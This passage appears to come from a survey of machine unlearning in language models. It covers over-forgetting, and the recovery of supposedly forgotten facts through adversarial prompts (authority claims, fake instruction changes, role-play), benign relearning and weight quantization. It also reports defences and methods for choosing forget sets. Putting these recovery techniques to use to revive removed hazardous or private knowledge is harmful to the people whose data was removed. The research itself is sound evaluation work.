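| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Reference model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
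| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

The reference model retains the shared facts almost perfectly, but the nine unlearned models score between 33.5 and 74.0 on them. Those models also retain far more of the document targeted for unlearning than the reference model does. Their scores on general benchmarks fall by only 1% to 12%. NPO did not preserve the shared facts even with training on four other documents that state them.

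The exact size of the loss is less informative, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass in which the score for facts found only in retained documents fell below 70. Every method therefore shows damage by design. Some methods also fell much further below 70 than others, so it is unfair to compare the two versions of NPO. Comparing the columns is more reliable. For eight of the nine methods, shared facts suffered a larger percentage loss than facts found only in retained documents, and for RMU the losses were about equal.

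TOFU puts every fact about a forgotten author in the forget set, so its model utility score cannot detect the kind of over-forgetting that KnowUnDo and DUSK reveal.

### Leaving ordinary words alone

Another way to limit damage is to train only against the words that carry the information to be forgotten. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, choose these words with two assistant models. In one version, the first assistant is trained on all the data and the second only on the retain set. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the method applies gradient ascent to that token and the two on either side. It also trains on the retain set as usual. In an article about the pharmacist, the two assistants' probabilities would probably differ widely for "bankrupt" but be similar for "the".

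The best results came from very simple assistants that only count short word sequences and take up about 20 megabytes. On MUSE's news articles, they scored 0.20 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.17 for gradient difference and 0.55 before unlearning. Both methods removed almost all knowledge of the target articles. On TOFU, the truth-ratio score for retained authors rose from 0.39 to 0.44, but the score for general world facts fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

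Wan and colleagues describe the improvement as remarkable, but the model that unlearned news still lost nearly two-thirds of the knowledge it should have kept. This may be because choosing the right words to train against does not remove the overlap in how the model processes them. In Sondej and Yang's example, training only against the answer, "Paris", still moved the Madrid sentence 84% as much.

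Token selection and MemFlex address only part of Thaker and colleagues' criticism. They can preserve more of the knowledge a model should keep, but their main experiments still test forgotten and retained facts in separate questions.

### When a changed answer is not damage

A lower score on a retained question can also be a correct result. Thaker and colleagues point out that if the question depends on forgotten data, successful unlearning should make the model worse at it. RWKU, however, requires a model to forget a famous person completely but keep all neighbouring knowledge, which assumes that the two do not overlap. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medically harmless, but botulinum toxin is also a potential weapon, so it's unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should still answer.

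A reference model can help show whether a loss comes from unlearning or from having less training data. In *DUSK*, the reference model scored about four points lower than the original on facts found only in retained documents, so having less data could explain a loss of that size. On shared facts, it scored only 0.3 points lower, so unlearning caused nearly all of the unlearned models' loss there.

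The right comparison is less obvious when developers continue training a model after unlearning. They want it to learn new tasks without relearning the forgotten facts, and some defences rehearse this by applying a simulated update and training the model to resist it. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, argue that such a defence should not treat every change from the earlier model as harm. Let θ₀ be the weights after unlearning, E the change made by the defence, and Δ the simulated update. The defence can compare the updated model's predictions on retained text with either of two standards:

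- Comparing θ₀ + E + Δ with θ₀ penalises everything that the update changed, including useful learning.
- Comparing θ₀ + E + Δ with θ₀ + Δ penalises only what the defence added, because both models received the same update.

If the defence has not changed anything yet, E is zero and the second comparison shows no difference, but the first already pulls the model back towards its old predictions. In an experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, one training step on the penalty based on the first comparison made the model worse at a new task, while a step on the second penalty barely affected its performance on that task.

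Across 12 combinations of model, benchmark and unlearning method, the matched comparison reduced relearning every time and raised accuracy on new tasks by an average of 3.5 points. The unmatched comparison kept relearning similarly low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of the undefended model. It had prevented relearning partly by making the model worse at learning in general.

This argument covers changes caused by later training but not earlier damage. Li, Tao and colleagues start both models from θ₀, which has already gone through unlearning. If unlearning removed the pharmacist's shop address along with her bankruptcy, both models would start without the address, and the comparison would not count its loss as damage.

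### Using a forgotten fact from the prompt

Suppose the pharmacist pastes a court letter about her bankruptcy into a chatbot and asks what it means. A model that never saw the 2009 article could still explain the letter. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearned models can also use information given in the prompt. They made Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B forget 5% of TOFU's authors, then included the relevant fact with each question.

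All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using facts given in the prompt. On Gemma, performance dropped by 15.5% to 100%, with RMU and gradient ascent among the methods that reduced it to nearly zero. When the prompt stated that Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the model unlearned with NPO answered Tokyo, and the one unlearned with RMU produced meaningless fragments. Under the strict definition of unlearning, this is over-forgetting, because a reference model would use the prompt.

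Peng and colleagues' remedy adds a KL penalty to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the unlearned fact. The average score from a language-model judge rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen, while model utility hardly changed. The models could also use paraphrased facts, and the penalty still helped when the prompt contained conflicting information, though scores were lower.

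The improvement can weaken forgetting slightly. With NPO on Gemma, the score for answering without the fact in the prompt rose from 0.19 to 0.25. Peng and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile for material that is harmless but protected, such as a user's own records or a copyrighted chapter. Their argument does not apply to dangerous knowledge, where a developer may not want the model to help even a user who supplies some of the information.

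## Recovering facts that a model seemed to have forgotten

When a model stops giving an answer, the fact may be gone from its weights or only suppressed. To find out which, researchers try to recover the fact by changing the question, training the model a little further, or rounding its weights. Recovering the fact is evidence of suppression only if the same treatment would not also produce it in a model that never learned it, and not every study makes that comparison.

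### Changing the question

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, reports very high recovery of facts from models that had passed TOFU's test. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on all of TOFU's fictional authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of them, a soft prompt and in-context examples, leave the weights unchanged. They had forget quality scores of 0.27 and 0.41 on the 1% split and 0.006 or less on the 10% split, so the researchers did not test them further. The other four methods change the weights and scored much higher.

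The recovery test used eight families of prompts to ask each model the 40 questions about the two authors in the 1% split. Some prompts claimed authority or pretended to change the chatbot's instructions. Others gave it a role to play, or turned the question into a hypothetical, a multiple-choice item or a text to complete. A second language model wrote the prompts and rewrote those that failed. A third scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

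| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Leaks, all eight families | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Leaks, direct request | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Leaks, claimed authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Leaks, multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Leaks, text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

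Without unlearning, the average was 87.5%. At face value, then, the best of the four methods prevented only about one leak in six.

The leak rates are probably too high, though. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the SimNPO model had named the wrong occupations for both of an author's parents, but the judge gave the response 0.739. Several correct responses scored lower, so moving the threshold would not solve the problem. Another response stated the right answer but scored 0.190, just too low to count as a leak. The researchers cite the strong correlation between the judge's scores and ROUGE (r = 0.92) as support, but ROUGE can also score well-worded wrong answers too highly.

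Some answers are also easy to guess. The study's main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and another is that he is male. The study reports no leak rate for a model trained without these two authors, which would show how much guessing contributes. This is a serious gap because the procedure retries failed prompts. In the *Leak@k* experiments, a model that had never seen the forgotten authors still answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. The study also doesn't define the "unprotected base model" behind the 87.5% figure, though it is presumably the one trained on all the authors.

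It also gives no leak rate for the plain English questions. The direct requests added little to those questions and leaked about as much as most of the elaborate prompts, so it's unclear how much the strategic wording contributed.

Other leaks are hard to explain as guesses. The NPO model, for example, reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the professions of Nikolai Abilov's parents had shaped his writing. If most leaks were easy guesses, the same questions should have produced leaks in all four models, but the models' leakage scores were at most weakly correlated (r between −0.02 and 0.29). The study is good evidence that these models retained some of the facts, but poor evidence that they retained three-quarters of them. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post about the study, more modestly concludes that looking forgotten is not the same as resisting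 recovery.

Plain questions in other languages recovered very little. The researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) leaked. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In this test, a response counted as a leak if its ROUGE score was above 0.3. A correct response in Arabic script would score zero against an English answer, so the test may have missed some leaks. The study also gives no rate for the model before unlearning, so the 2.95% rate is weak evidence of how much the model forgot.

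### Training the model a little more

Relearning tests train an unlearned model briefly on further text to see whether the forgotten facts return. If that text contains the answers, the model may be learning them again rather than recovering them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that an earlier test trained the model on the first three Harry Potter novels, which directly answer some of its Harry Potter questions.

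The remedy is to give a reference model the same extra training and compare the two models' gains, as Dorna and colleagues did when they tested measures of forgetting.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, also made sure that the extra training could not teach the answers. They define removal by the condition

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer to a question. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the answer had been 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

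To test this, they divided the facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some facts would not help anyone guess the rest. One set consisted of events of the 20th century and their years. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, trained it on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. Their score is

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after the extra training) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

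For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained questions to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten years remained high after the extra training.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions had four options and guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 53%, so the model has regained about 79% of its original above-chance accuracy.

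The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same extra training, so these two methods had brought the model close to one that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning withstands recovery, though they tried only one such dataset. Their finding agrees with the evidence that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove, and it is a reason not to rely on TOFU alone.

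Deeb and Roger acknowledge that failing to recover facts doesn't prove they were removed. If each hidden fact were stored in a different part of the network, training on some might not recover the others. They tried to build a difficult case of this kind by teaching a model birthdays through the first half of its layers and unlearning some of them through the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but the extra training quickly restored it to 83%.

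Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, ran a larger test with the same kind of control, on models that the *OpenUnlearning* project had released for TOFU's 10% split. They trained each model, and the reference model, on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on the others. They counted a fact as revived if the ROUGE score of the model's answer returned to half of the original model's score. The unlearning method did not reliably predict the revival rate. Gradient difference models had a rate of 0.025 with some settings and 0.80 with others, and for RMU the rates were 0 and 0.695. The models that resisted revival were those with a high Unlearning Depth Score, the measure that copies activations between models.

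They also looked for traces of the facts before any extra training. They decoded activations in the middle and later layers into words and checked whether the forgotten author's name was among the ten strongest candidates even though the model didn't write it. In 85% of 398 unlearned models, such traces were more common than in the reference model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports similar traces on MUSE's news articles, where small decoders recovered wording from the activations of models that reproduced almost none of it.

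In Song and colleagues' tests, models with more traces relearned the facts in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70), but the traces predicted which facts would return no better than chance. A developer could use the audit to reject a model, but not to show that a specific fact, such as a pharmacist's bankruptcy, will stay forgotten. The audit also failed as a training target. When the researchers trained models to show fewer traces, the audit score improved, falling from 0.67 to 0.55, but the revival rate rose from 0.28 to 0.39.

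### Why harmless text can bring facts back

The extra training text can be innocuous. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on some of the forgotten questions, leaving out every question that mentioned a particular book. After light unlearning, the retrained model named the missing book more than 70% of the time. Recovery was less successful after more thorough unlearning or when relearning ran for more than 40 steps.

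In another experiment, the researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then trained it on general information from public articles that answered none of the test questions. A language model rated the answers out of 10. The original model scored 5.9, which fell to 1.0 after unlearning with NPO and rose to 5.1 after relearning. Since unlearned models of this kind often write gibberish, part of the increase may come from restored fluency rather than knowledge.

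To see how harmless text could have this effect, they trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", and it began to produce "Mark" again too. Unlearning had made each name improbable but had left the link between them intact. After 17 steps of relearning, the model produced the pair in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. A fact that appears many times in the training data may therefore be easier to revive as well as harder to remove.

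Relearning may depend more on shared wording than on a shared subject. Tests on the *BLUR* benchmark showed that relearning works better when the training text is closer to the forgotten subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) object that the benchmark's sets of text differed in size, so models trained on larger sets took more steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of closer text disappeared. When the forgotten subject was Harry Potter, meaningless placeholder text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

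They then used TOFU to test the effects of subject and sentence form separately. The model had to recover the full names of forgotten authors from questions that gave their birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set had other questions about the same authors, and the other had questions in the same form about different authors. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered none of the names, even though the set contains them. Training on the second set restored forgotten names within a few steps.

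Yoon and colleagues explain this by comparing the wording that many answers share, such as "The full name of the author is", with the name that comes after it. The shared wording became improbable faster than the name. Relearning on sentences of the same form makes that wording probable again, and the name follows, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony". This could also explain why Song and colleagues could not predict which facts would return, since restoring a common form of answer would help all of them.

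The explanation suggests paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, as a simple precaution. When Yoon and colleagues did this, no names came back after 50 steps of unlearning, and the average score on retained authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16. However, TOFU is a favourable case because its questions are unusually uniform. The gain would probably be smaller for newspaper articles, which already vary more in wording.

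### Rounding the weights

A forgotten fact can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Developers often quantize a model to save memory, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had unlearned MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that protect the retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

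The table gives ROUGE scores out of 100, at full precision and then after 4-bit quantization.

| Model | News: reciting | News: questions | Books: reciting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 99.8 → 85.3 |
| Reference model | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 14.3 → 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 0 → 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 13.0 → 75.6 |
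| NPO with KL penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 12.4 → 70.9 |

The reference model hardly changes when quantized, so quantization does not create the knowledge. On the news articles, the unlearned models score almost as high as the quantized original. The percentages are harder to interpret than the table, because a model that has never seen the news articles scores about half as high as the original on questions about them. Gradient ascent without protection for retained text was the only method after which quantization recovered nothing, and that method had destroyed the model.

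The cause is the size of the weight changes. Quantization replaces each weight w in a block with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 0.8, the step is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.24. With 4 bits, both values become 0.2 and the change vanishes. With 8 bits, they become about 0.231 and 0.238, so most of the change survives. This fits the experiments, in which 8-bit models behaved much like those at full precision. A change smaller than the step can still tip a weight over a rounding boundary, but a change of 0.01 would do so for only about one weight in ten.

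Unlearning makes only small changes to a model's weights, to avoid damaging the model. MUSE, for example, uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B. GPTQ and AWQ, two more refined ways of rounding the weights, gave nearly the same results on the news articles as simpler rounding.

### Defences and how they fared

To help unlearning survive rounding, Zhang and colleagues made larger weight changes by raising the learning rate. They limited the damage by updating only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the score for reciting Harry Potter then stayed at about 16 after quantization, instead of rising to 76 as it had before. The side effects could be severe. With gradient difference, scores on two tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge fell to almost zero. They also found the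 method very sensitive to its settings.

Other proposals change where or how the updates happen. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in LoRA adapters. This may make unlearning more robust to quantization but more vulnerable to relearning, since Hu and colleagues found that models unlearned through LoRA were particularly easy to restore by relearning. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) accounts for rounding during unlearning and reports much more durable forgetting on MUSE at a similar utility.

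MASC, the method with a built-in stopping point, also held up fairly well under 4-bit quantization. Di Gennaro and colleagues report that its score on questions about the forgotten news rose from 19 to 29, compared with 35 for the quantized reference model. Some knowledge probably came back, but the score stayed below the reference model's because the MASC model had initially forgotten more than necessary.

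Against relearning, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use sharpness-aware minimization. They had found that one pass over as few as 20 forgotten examples could start to undo NPO on hazardous biology. Their defence treats relearning as a small change δ to the weights and prepares for the worst one:

minimise over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

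The limit ρ sets how large a change the model should withstand. Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so they move the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, this amounts to minimising

L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

The second term penalises steepness in the forget loss. If the loss is flat around the unlearned model, a few steps of training in any direction should not change it much. Fan, Jia and colleagues report consistently better resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE.

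In a later test, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) added the technique to RMU and another method, CRISP, and then retrained the models on related paragraphs that left out the answers. The technique had almost no benefit, changing accuracy after relearning by only about one percentage point. According to the paper, it helps more when unlearning can change more of the weights, and RMU changes only a few neighbouring layers, while CRISP changes only a LoRA adapter. If so, the technique may still work for methods such as NPO when they update the whole model.

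Deeb and Roger similarly tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material so that later training cannot easily restore it. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model, so a defence that withstands training at one learning rate may fail at another.

Comparisons between defences can also mislead if one model had forgotten more than the other before the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* therefore used Deeb and Roger's test to compare saved versions with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten questions. Its method, which limits changes to minor directions in the activations, still allowed less recovery on both datasets. This is stronger evidence than most defences have, but it comes from the paper that proposed the method.

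### Facts that return from outside the model

Even a model with no trace of a fact can state it if the prompt contains it. Suppose a developer has removed the pharmacist's bankruptcy from the weights of a chatbot that can search the web. When someone asks about her, the chatbot may find the old court notice and repeat the information. Shumailov and colleagues called this "ununlearning" in 2024.

This is not strictly a failure of unlearning, though the difference would matter little to the pharmacist. A reference model would also use what it found, and Peng and colleagues' penalty deliberately preserves this ability.

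The developer would also have to remove the fact from data stored outside the model. Xu and colleagues list search indexes, caches, long-term memories and records of an agent's earlier actions. Deleting the original document is not enough if the system has already summarized it. The developer does not control every copy, and an outside company's confirmation that it has deleted one is not proof.

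Xu and colleagues propose judging removal across the whole system. The developer lists every route by which the fact could come back and sets a limit in advance on how much of its influence may remain on each. Every route must stay within its limit under each kind of attack tested, both right after removal and after later updates. If the developer skips a required test, the claim of removal is unsupported. A chatbot could pass on the day of removal and fail a month later because its search index has picked up another copy of the 2009 article.

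## Finding everything that supports a fact

Someone who wants a model to forget a song or her birthplace usually has no list of the texts involved, so the developer has to find them. The model may have learned the song from copies, quotations and paraphrases, and it may be able to infer the birthplace from other facts it has learned. The developer can therefore leave some of this support out of the forget set, or include text that the model should keep.

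### How far a song spreads

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built CleanSlate, a benchmark for this step. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The goal is only to stop a model from reciting a work, so the benchmark also includes 12,088 questions to test whether the model can still answer questions about the content.

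The researchers first searched for exact word sequences from each work in text used late in pretraining the open OLMo 3 models. Words from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents. Matches of five or more words covered 94% of the lyrics, and matches of 25 or more covered 56%. Besides lyrics sites, the song appears in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. Across all the works, the median number of matching documents was 119. This count includes coincidental matches of common phrases, but the search misses paraphrases, translations and copies with different formatting.

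Some of the supporting text can be older than the work itself. About 20% of "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, matched text collected before the song was released, because it quotes a poem from 1910. A developer who deleted every copy of the song would still leave the poem in the data.

A model can complete lyrics it has never seen. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 32B assigned high probabilities to parts of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, although it was released after both models' training data was collected. Its chorus is so repetitive that the prompt nearly contains the answer. A reference model might also recite some passages of a requested song, so insisting on removing all of them may cause over-forgetting.

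### Using a search engine to choose the forget set

CleanSlate's main experiment used six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For nearly all of them, Jha and colleagues picked 50 works that the model could partly recite and asked for their removal. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters of the work, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters.

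They built forget sets using BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They ran it on part of OLMo 3's main pretraining data and on the smaller late-stage collection. They also searched for the longest exact matches and, for comparison, built a forget set from the test passages themselves. The table shows the average results with SimNPO. The middle columns give the percentage of extractable passages that could no longer be extracted, and the last gives the change in average accuracy on six general tests, in percentage points.

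| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Works to keep | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, main pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
| BM25, late-stage data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, late-stage data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| Test passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

With all three search methods, the works that the model should have kept lost slightly more on average than the requested ones, but results varied widely between models. With BM25 on the main pretraining data, requested passages fell by 43% in OLMo 3 32B but only 1% in OLMo 3 7B. For the four models outside the OLMo family, the searched text was only a stand-in for their real training data.

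Using the test passages as the forget set removed nearly everything requested, but it also removed most of the extractable passages from songs and books that nobody had asked to remove. Llama 3.1 8B lost all the extractable passages in both groups, and its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 38 points. Jha and colleagues treat this forget set as a check on the experiment rather than a practical option, but a songwriter who submitted her lyrics with a removal request would give the developer much the same text.

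The search methods' poor results don't prove that they found the wrong documents. On three of the models, Jha and colleagues reused the forget sets drawn from the main pretraining data with other unlearning methods. SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested passages, RMU 32.8% and UNDIAL 98.2%. The settings may explain part of this gap, since SimNPO trained for one pass instead of two and gave the forget term an eighth of the weight. UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages that should have stayed, and no combination of forget set and method was selective.

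The retain set probably made the damage worse because it was always ordinary Wikipedia text, which looks little like song lyrics. Earlier experiments with invented authors showed that unrelated text can be poor at protecting what a model should keep, so a retain set of other songs might have worked better.

### Why influence functions do not yet solve the search

Text search finds documents that resemble the song, which may not be the ones that taught the model to recite it. Influence functions address this more directly by estimating how the model would change if a training example were missing. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. If a developer removed document z from n training documents and retrained, the loss on a target passage would rise by approximately

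(1/n) · ∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is a gradient, which lists how much the loss on a text changes with each weight. H describes the curvature of the training loss. A high value means the passage would become less probable without z.

For a language model with eight billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers can only approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they want to score, and computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as another pass of training on it. A developer could use text search to narrow down the candidates, but would then never score the documents that the search missed.

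A model that has memorized a chorus predicts it almost perfectly, so its gradient on each copy is close to zero. Each of the 147 documents may get a low score, even if removing all of them would make a large difference. The formula also assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of pretraining.

Datamodels avoid this formula by training many models on random subsets of the data and recording how the outputs depend on which examples were included. Repeating pretraining that many times is infeasible for a large model. Jha and colleagues describe applying either technique to a corpus of trillions of tokens as an open challenge.

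### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a perfect search for copies of a fact would miss other facts that imply it. Suppose a model has to forget that Anna is Ben's mother. It no longer gives that answer, but it still identifies Carl as Anna's husband and Ben's father. Anyone who gets these two facts can conclude that Anna is probably Ben's mother. She could be his stepmother, but a good guess may be enough to expose a private fact. The supporting facts might come from a wedding notice and a school newsletter, neither of which mentions Anna and Ben together.

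Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call removal "deep" if nobody can deduce the fact from what the model still knows. Let K be the facts that the model knew, U the facts it has forgotten, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Ω(K∖U, R) is everything that follows from the remaining facts by applying the rules again and again. Deep unlearning of a fact k requires that

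k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

In the example, the model would have to forget the target fact and either Anna's marriage to Carl or Carl's relationship to Ben. If it also knew that Anna is the mother of Ben's sister, it would have to forget one of the facts behind that conclusion too.

To test this, Wu and colleagues created a dataset now called Eval-DU, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people. It also has 48 rules, including the one about husbands and fathers. A minimal set is a group of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce, when removing only some of them would not. For more than half of the facts, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

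They score a method by recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has forgotten, using the minimal set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. Even with a recall of 0.75, the model may still be able to deduce the target, because a single unbroken chain of facts is enough.

Wu and colleagues tried gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and the "Who's Harry Potter" method on four models with up to eight billion weights. Removing a single target fact was easy, but in doing so the methods either had low recall or made the model lose more than 20% of the unrelated facts. This isn't surprising, since none of these methods looks for supporting facts, and a model would forget them only as a side effect. Larger models did better, possibly because they capture the relations between facts better.

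### Breaking the chains with fewer deletions

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the supporting facts before unlearning. Their method, DUMIC, works in three steps:

1. It asks the model what it knows about the subject of the target fact, then about each person or thing in the answers, until it has chains of facts that lead to the other half of the target. It also decodes the model's activations into words, to find related names that the model did not mention.
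2. A second language model discards chains that connect the two names without implying the target. DUMIC also drops chains containing facts that the original model doesn't know with enough confidence.
3. From the remaining chains, it selects the set of facts that breaks all of them at the lowest total cost, known as a minimum cut. The cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it.

For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because both are Arthur's children, or because both are Molly's. These two chains contain four facts, but deleting one fact about each parent breaks both chains. If the model assigns 90% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father and 70% to Arthur being Ginny's, DUMIC deletes the fact about Ginny.

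Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, using two models that are large for this research. The table gives their results for NPO with training on a retain set. "Chains" measures how far the model's confidence has fallen in the weakest fact of each supporting chain, where 1 means every chain is broken. "Neighbours" is the share of nearby facts on which the model gives the same answer as before.

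| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: chains | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours | Gemma 4 31B: chains | Gemma 4 31B: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut breaks nearly as many chains as deleting all the supporting facts, with much less damage. On Gemma, it avoids most of the damage but leaves many chains usable, perhaps partly because the search missed them. The search yielded 1,376 valid chains for Gemma, while a search of a fact network built from the novels found 2,794. The method also became less effective as requests included more targets. With Qwen, the average chain score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

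The scores leave out some things that matter to a developer. The neighbours score excludes supporting facts, so forgetting who Ginny's father is does not count as damage. The chain score measures the model's confidence in single facts, but not whether the model can combine them.

Deep unlearning also requires more than the formal definition of unlearning does. A reference model trained without any text saying that Anna is Ben's mother would still learn the facts about Carl, and could infer from them that she is. To prevent this, a developer has to delete facts about Carl that he may not want removed. That may be justified for a dangerous recipe, but it is harder to defend for an ordinary privacy request.

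### Testing questions that take several steps

Qian and colleagues tested whether models can still use forgotten facts in reasoning. One of their six question types chains two facts. For example, to say which continent Louis Joseph's country of citizenship is on, the model has to know that he was French, but it isn't asked for that directly. Another type requires the model to rule out alternatives, and a third requires it to reason backwards from a false consequence.

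They measured how much accuracy a model lost on each type, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | False consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

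NPO removed most of the accuracy on direct questions but less than a third of the accuracy on questions that involve elimination or a false consequence. However, RMU removed 81% of the accuracy on elimination questions, and gradient ascent removed 89% on those with a false consequence, so no type of question is always the hardest to suppress. Earlier benchmarks of multi-step questions mostly used chains and would have missed much of this variation.

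It's unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from facts the model was supposed to forget, because a question that rules out some alternatives makes the answer easier to guess, and Qian and colleagues do not compare the results with a reference model. Their recovery tests, which included repeated sampling and quantization, often restored more answers to multi-step questions than to direct ones.

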